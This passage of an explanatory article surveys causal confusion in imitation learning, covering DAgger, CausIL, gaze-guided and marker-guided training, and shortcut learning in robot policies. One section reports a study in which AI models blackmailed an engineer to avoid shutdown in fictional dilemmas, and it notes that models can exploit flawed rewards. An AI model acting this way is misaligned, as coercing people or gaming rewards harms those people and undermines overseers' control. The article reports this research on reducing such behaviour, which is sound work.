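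With two levels of severity, the formula amounts to extending a straight line. Suppose 60% of patients are severely ill, and a doctor steps up treatment whenever a patient is severely ill. A laboratory test reads high for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The learner sees the test results and the doctor's actions, but not the severity.

| Patients | High test result | Doctor steps up treatment |
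|---|---|---|
| Normal heart rate now, normal an hour ago | 32% | 20% |
| Normal heart rate now, abnormal an hour ago | 50% | 50% |
| All patients, if everyone's heart rate were normal now | 56% | 60% (calculated) |

From the top row to the second, the share of patients with high results rises by 18 points and the share given stronger treatment rises by 30. High results are 24 points more common among all patients than in the top row, so stronger treatment should be 24 × 30/18, or 40 points, more common. Adding 40 points to the top row's share gives 60%, the true share of severe cases. CausIL would therefore step up treatment for patients with a normal heart rate.

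The calculation works only if the two groups have clearly different test results. If the rates were 32% and 34% instead, a one-point error in the doctor's treatment rate for the second group would change the answer by 12 points. The method also needs overlap, which here means every recorded state occurs at every level of severity.

The answer to this causal question isn't always the best policy. If the two groups in the table are the same size, 35% of the patients who really have a normal heart rate are severely ill. Suppose a second hospital gives everyone a drug that makes the heart rate normal, so 60% of its patients with a normal heart rate are severely ill.

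| Policy for patients with a normal heart rate | Agreement with the doctor in the original hospital | Agreement in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Never step up treatment (cloning from heart rate alone) | 65% | 40% |
| Always step up treatment (CausIL) | 35% | 60% |
| Step up treatment when the test result is high | 80% | 80% |

CausIL is better than cloning from heart rate alone only in the second hospital. Following the test result is better than both, because CausIL uses the test during training but ignores it afterwards. Ignoring the test protects CausIL if the test changes. If new equipment gave high results to a random half of patients, following the test would match the doctor for only 50% of patients, while CausIL would still match for 60%. Bo and Ghassami agree that cloning from the measurements is sensible when conditions stay the same.

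The researchers tested the method on hourly intensive-care records from several hospitals. The learner saw five vital signs, including heart rate and blood pressure. The hidden condition was the level of lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate poor circulation, and the learner received a noisy measurement of it. When the researchers changed the mix of patients or the noise in the measurement, CausIL's choices stayed closer to the expert's than those of cloning with or without the measurement.

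The records contained no treatment decisions, so the researchers programmed an artificial expert that chose among three levels of treatment by a fixed rule. The rule used only the current vital signs and the previous lactate level, as the theory requires.

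## Queries, experiments, explanations and more varied data

Instruments, weights and bounds extract more information from existing data, but they rely on assumptions that may not be testable with that data. Developers can sometimes replace those assumptions with new information by asking the expert more questions, changing the task conditions, having the expert point out what mattered, or collecting demonstrations from more places.

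### Asking the expert about the learner's own runs

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to stop a clone's errors from compounding. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy perform the task, and record every situation it reaches. In early rounds, the expert can take over some of the steps so that a weak policy doesn't ruin the whole run.
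3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best.

In the example of the car with a dashboard lamp, the vision system misreads 5% of frames. In the driver's recordings, it detected a person 58 times while the lamp was off, but someone was really there only 19 of those times, so the trained policy never started to brake. Suppose this policy drives for another 1,000 frames in a simulator, with someone in the road in 200 of them. It never brakes, so the lamp stays off throughout. The expert reviews the frames and answers "brake" for those 200.

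The combined data contain 1,800 frames with the lamp off, and someone is in the road in 220 of them. The vision system detects a person in 209 of those 220 frames and in 79 of the other 1,580, so 73% of its detections are now right. The best predictor therefore brakes whenever the vision system detects a person, whether the lamp is on or off.

One round is enough here because the learner's last action controls the lamp in the new frames, whereas the expert's last action controlled it in the demonstrations. The expert's answers still depend on the road.

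DAgger does not give the learner information that only the expert has. If a drone's camera misses brake lights, the expert's answers won't make them visible, even after many rounds. DAgger can help if the learner's history eventually reveals the hidden fact, as Swamy and colleagues showed.

The main drawback is the demand on the expert's time, since a single round in this example takes 1,000 answers. *GABRIL* calls querying the expert at every step "prohibitively expensive". Experts may also answer badly. For example, a driver watching a recording can't feel how the car responds to the wheel. The learner also has to make its own mistakes, which rules out public roads and real patients. If the demonstrations come from an old archive, the experts who gave them may no longer be available.

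DAgger is therefore most practical when the expert is a program and the task runs in a simulator. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games and a handwriting task. When a person supplies the corrections, there are usually few of them. Larchenko and colleagues, for example, collected 70 for their coffee-station task.

### Changing how a run begins

An experimenter who can choose where each demonstration starts can learn something about causes without asking the expert anything. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, used this approach to find and hide irrelevant features.

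Suppose an experimenter starts 200 simulated drives and tosses a coin before each one to decide whether someone is standing in the road. The coin toss affects what the camera shows, and it affects the driver's actions because the driver brakes when someone is there. It doesn't affect the lamp in the first frame, because the driver hasn't responded yet. The method therefore keeps the camera's view of the road and hides the lamp.

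The method keeps a feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature in the first frame and to one of the expert's actions in the next few steps. It has to use the first frame because, a moment later, the person has made the driver brake and the braking has turned on the lamp, so the person, the braking and the lamp are all related.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited runs, the method almost never hides a feature the expert uses. They assume that the expert follows the same rule throughout and reacts within a fixed number of steps, and that the random starts cover every possible state. The method can still keep a useless feature. For example, a pedestrian's shadow depends on where the pedestrian stands, so the shadow would pass the test even if the driver ignored it.

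The researchers tried the method on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. They added a coloured square or a moving dot to the image to show the expert's previous action. Over five training runs, hiding the features that failed the test gave much better results than plain cloning. On the cart, the method performed almost as well as a policy trained with the symbol covered by hand. It performed less well on the arm, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the image.

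The calculation takes only milliseconds per pair of variables for 1,000 runs. Most of the work is in collecting new demonstrations from random starts, which is easy with a robot on a table but out of the question with patients. The method also handles only irrelevant features that the learner can see, not hidden confounders.

### Trial runs on a two-armed robot

De Haan and colleagues' subset search needed features that were already separate, which camera images rarely provide. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that separating them beforehand isn't necessary. They added the search to ACT, a widely used robot policy that predicts a sequence of movements at once, and called the result Causal-ACT.

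In their simulation, one arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes sat in fixed positions during training, and the researchers removed them for the test. ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, although the task had not changed.

Causal-ACT represents each camera image with 153,600 numbers and, like the original search, trains on random subsets of them. It then chooses the final subset based on 50 trial runs, each scored from 1 to 4 by how far the robot got through the task.

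| Policy | Success after the extra cubes were removed |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained with six extra cubes in varied positions and colours | 34% |
| ACT, trained with one to six extra cubes in varied positions and colours | 91% |
| Causal-ACT | 82% |
| Causal-ACT with a randomly chosen subset | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with all the numbers | 2% |

(These are averages over three training runs. The paper's text gives 88% for Causal-ACT, but in its table that is the share of attempts in which the robot touched the cube.)

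A random subset accounts for about two-fifths of the gain over ACT, so some of the benefit comes from training with missing inputs rather than from finding the right ones. Fifty scores are also too few to separate the effects of 153,600 numbers. The search probably found a subset that worked without identifying the true causes of the expert's movements. The paper doesn't specify whether the extra cubes were on the table during the trial runs. If they were, a policy that relied on them would have scored well, and the search would have been unlikely to reject it.

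Causal-ACT needed no new demonstrations and added about ten minutes to a 55-minute training run, but it required an automatic score for every trial. Varying the number of cubes worked better, but it meant collecting new demonstrations and knowing beforehand that the cubes might change.

### Experts who show what mattered

The expert usually knows that the other cubes are irrelevant, and one way to capture this knowledge is to record where the expert looks. *GABRIL* uses an eye tracker for this. For each frame, the researchers combine the gaze points from that moment with those shortly before and after it, and blur them into a map of the important regions. They then add a term to the usual cloning loss:

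L = L_cloning + λ × L_gaze.

L_gaze is the average squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the network's image-processing layers are most active, and λ sets how much this difference counts. The demonstrations still contain the same misleading correlations, but training now penalizes the network for responding to regions the expert ignored. The network doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

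The researchers collected 71 minutes of human driving in a simulator, divided into 200 demonstrations. The driving score combines measures such as distance completed and collisions.

| Method | Score on routes in the training data | Score on new routes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 49.7 | 17.0 |
| *GABRIL* | 57.9 | 25.6 |
| AGIL, an older method that also needs gaze data while driving | 52.7 | 25.4 |

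The paper's headline claim of a 76% advantage compares methods by their improvement over plain cloning. On familiar routes, *GABRIL* gained 8.2 points and the next best method gained 4.7. Both *GABRIL* and plain cloning still lost more than half of their score on new routes.

The team also recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. Combining *GABRIL* with an older gaze method raised scores by an average of 22.7% over plain cloning, and by 32.7% when the screen also showed the previous action. In two of the games, the method still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the recordings.

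Gaze is an imperfect guide to causes. A driver may look at a billboard that has no effect on their driving, or respond to something at the edge of vision without looking at it. Gaze also shows only where a person is looking, so a robot can't learn from it whether a cup's colour or its position matters. The researchers say their method is not designed to stop a policy from copying its own past actions.

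*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets the teacher be more specific. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter before a demonstration, and says things like "pick up the cup" while giving it. Software blacks out everything else in the recorded images. A first network learns the task from these masked images, and part of its internal summary has to match the markers' positions. A second network then learns to produce the same summary from ordinary images, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

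If a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of the cup, "reach for the cup" and "reach 10 cm to the right of the bowl" predict every demonstrated movement equally well. With the bowl blacked out, the first network can learn only to reach for the cup. But the second network sees the bowl again and could work out the cup's position from it. The team also collects images of other arrangements, with markers but no demonstrated movements, which can stop the bowl's position from predicting the cup's.

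In a study with ten users, each person had five minutes to teach a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations in that time, or about nine when they also used markers and speech. The researchers trained each method on seven minutes of these demonstrations and tested it three times in each of nine arrangements. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests (roughly 21 of 27) and plain cloning in about 40% (roughly 11 of 27).

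That is a large difference for little extra work, but the test was small, and eight of the ten users had worked with robots before. The test also doesn't separate the effect of knowing what matters from the effect of the extra images. The same problem affects a simulated task where a robot had to pick up a block from the middle of a table after seeing demonstrations only at the sides. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL's second network had also trained on marked images of random arrangements.

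The largest real tests of CIVIL involved four table-top tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. For a task like selling, it would be much harder to attach a marker to whatever the expert was responding to.

### Training on reasons

Where markers won't do, an expert can explain a decision in words. An explanation can separate causes that the demonstrations don't separate at all.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents to imitate an expert that always picked the odd object out. In one experiment, that object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the expert's choices which feature mattered. The researchers also trained the agents to predict an explanation of each choice that mentioned only one of these features. They then tested the agents on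 sets where one object had an odd colour, another an odd shape and a third an odd texture. The agents consistently chose according to the feature in their explanations.

Language models show a similar effect, although its source is less clear. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions that ended with the answer in a box. Two rules fit these examples equally well, "box every answer" and "box answers to maths problems". The researchers wanted the model to learn the first rule, and tested it on questions unrelated to maths.

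| Sentence added to each training example | Boxed answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The stated rule worked best, but a sentence that never mentions boxes produced more than half the improvement. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Comparing training with and without reasons can therefore exaggerate how much the reasons themselves matter.

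The largest study of this kind is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic. The company had earlier tested AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three of these tests.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still made the right choice in every example, but now it usually gave ethical reasons. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

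In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the reasoning again mattered most. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

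The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on cases similar to the test raised the test score without a matching improvement in the audit, so the score became a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

These experiments measure generalisation, or whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, but they don't directly measure causal confusion. To do that, the researchers would have had to plant a feature that accompanied good behaviour in training, then separate the two and see which one the model followed. A model trained on bare refusals may have failed because it learned to refuse only in scenes that resemble the training examples, or for some other reason. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. Anthropic has still used these methods on every production model since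 Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger setting than any of the robot studies.

Experts can also be wrong about why their actions succeed. A salesperson may sincerely explain that discounts persuade hesitant customers, when the discounts go to large customers who would have bought anyway. A model trained on that explanation would learn this mistaken belief as well as the habit of giving discounts.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

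A system that can run its own experiments doesn't have to trust the expert's explanation. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to experiment purely by imitation.

One experiment used small systems of five variables, A to E, with connections that changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained by behaviour cloning on records of the expert. D never influenced E in those records, even indirectly.

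The researchers then let the learner act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the ideal ones than to those of rules based on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables and a hint about which five mattered, it experimented on the right five, even in combinations it had never seen.

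A learner can acquire a method for finding causes from passive data, but only if the data contain experiments and the learner can run its own at the test stage. Observations alone were not enough at that stage. The expert also had no private information, because the learner watched it find out how each system worked. This avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a learner treats its own choice as evidence of what an expert knew.

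Most archives of expert work are less helpful. Ordinary sales calls, for example, contain no deliberate trials of a discount, so a model trained to imitate the sellers won't learn to run one. Text from the internet does include experiments, in scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs. The researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, on a written version of the odd-one-out task. After four worked examples, it could experiment to find a kind of difference that had not mattered in any of them, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

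All the systems in these experiments were small, with a handful of variables and a short list of possible actions. Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to larger systems, and say that confounding remains a problem for passive learners.

### The argument from scale

Some people expect causal confusion to fade as AI systems grow, without any special remedy, for three reasons. Varied data break accidental correlations, because a feature that accompanies success in one place won't do so everywhere. Large models can infer context that nobody recorded. And reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions, so it no longer has to infer the effects of actions from what happened to the expert.

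Each premise is right about some errors.

| Source of error | More varied data | A larger model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature, such as the camera angle | Helps if the feature varies separately from the task | Doesn't help if the two always go together | Helps if relying on the feature sometimes fails |
| A trace of the learner's own last action | Helps if the recordings include more starts, stops and corrections | Helps if the model reads the scene more accurately | Helps, because the learner's own actions now leave the trace |
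| A hidden factor that leaves clues in the record | Helps the model learn the clues | Helps | Helps |
| A hidden factor that leaves no clues | Doesn't help if every source has it | Doesn't help | Shows an action's average effect, but not when the expert would have used it |
| Failures missing from the record | Helps if the new sources kept theirs | Doesn't help | Helps, because the learner produces its own failures |
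| A reward that measures the wrong thing | Helps if people judge cases where the reward and the goal differ | Doesn't help by itself | Can make the error worse |

Robotics is a good test of the first premise. Open X-Embodiment contains over a million episodes of robot recordings from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on this data. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but the Coke can appeared only in recordings from a different source than the spoon task, and the test scene presumably looked more like those recordings.

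The collection is large, but each laboratory's part of it is narrow and looks unlike the others. Xing and colleagues give a formula for two equally large sets of recordings that have no tasks or camera angles in common, assuming that tasks and angles are unrelated within each set:

strength of the link between task and camera angle = 4/(C + 4).

The strength of the link between task and angle is 1 if each determines the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. C measures the variety of tasks and angles within the two sets, in bits. If each laboratory records one task from one angle, C is 0 and the strength is 1. If each records four tasks of its own from four angles of its own, in every combination, C is 8 and the strength falls to 1/3. But you can still tell from the angle which laboratory made a recording, and so rule out half the tasks. Adding a million more episodes of the original kind would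 not change the link, but it would disappear if both laboratories recorded all eight tasks from all eight angles.

The same thing happened on a real robot. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose policy, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and demonstrations of another filmed from a second viewpoint. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

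This kind of shortcut persists in robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models. *LangForce* (2026) attributes it to recordings in which the scene almost determines the goal, so a policy can do well in training without using the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) adds that instructions in robot datasets are often less varied than the images. A policy can also respond to the wrong aspect of an instruction. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" accompanied a downward movement in training and could still trigger that movement when the red object was at the top.

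Developers can weaken such shortcuts once they know about them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces how, in a network's early layers, visual cues pull a policy's actions away from the instruction, and proposes training that makes the policy rely more on language. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) estimates how strongly each part of an image influences a robot's actions, and reports that these estimates predict how well the policy copes with new surroundings. But correcting one kind of shortcut can leave others in place. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that its method targets changes in appearance and viewpoint but does not cover starting positions, object layouts or the demonstrator's style. It also notes that the same background can be irrelevant in one task and important in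 another, so a fixed list of features to ignore would not work across tasks.

Varied data helps less against a confounder that is present in every source. Suppose ten firms pool 1,000 sales calls each, and large customers are more likely to buy. Sellers at some firms chat about the weather mostly with large customers, and sellers at others mostly with small ones, so small talk no longer predicts a sale in the pooled data. But sellers at all ten firms offer discounts mostly to large customers. If nobody records customer size, discounts look as effective in the pooled data as they do in each firm's own. Adding one firm that offered discounts at random would reveal more about their effect than adding a hundred more firms like the first ten.

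The second premise, that a larger model could infer the customer's size, is sometimes true. A model given a recording of the whole call may infer size from the customer's questions, just as a learner with enough cameras can infer that a horn has sounded. It could then compare discounted and undiscounted calls to similar customers. This works only if the recording contains clues to the customer's size, and a larger model is still prone to self-delusion once it starts to act.

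Reinforcement learning is the strongest part of the argument because it changes how the data arise. If a system tosses a coin to decide when to offer a discount, large and small customers are equally likely to get one. Its results will show that calls succeed about as often without a discount, so it can stop offering discounts even if it never identifies customer size as the confounder.

Experimenting works only if the system tries both actions. A policy that starts as a perfect clone of a seller who always offers a discount will never make a call without one unless something makes it explore. The system also learns only about the outcome that the reward measures, which is how Tien and colleagues' feeding robot went wrong. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards in reinforcement learning.

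Reinforcement learning, like learning from demonstrations, needs varied situations. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used conversations without software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail, because the model had not learned how to behave when it could act for itself. They later added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the same conversations. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, the model improved faster on the dilemma tests.

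Real-world practice can be expensive or dangerous, so developers often train a policy in a simulator or a world model. The policy then learns the consequences of its actions in that model, which may have causal errors. For example, world models trained on careful driving can fail to predict crashes.
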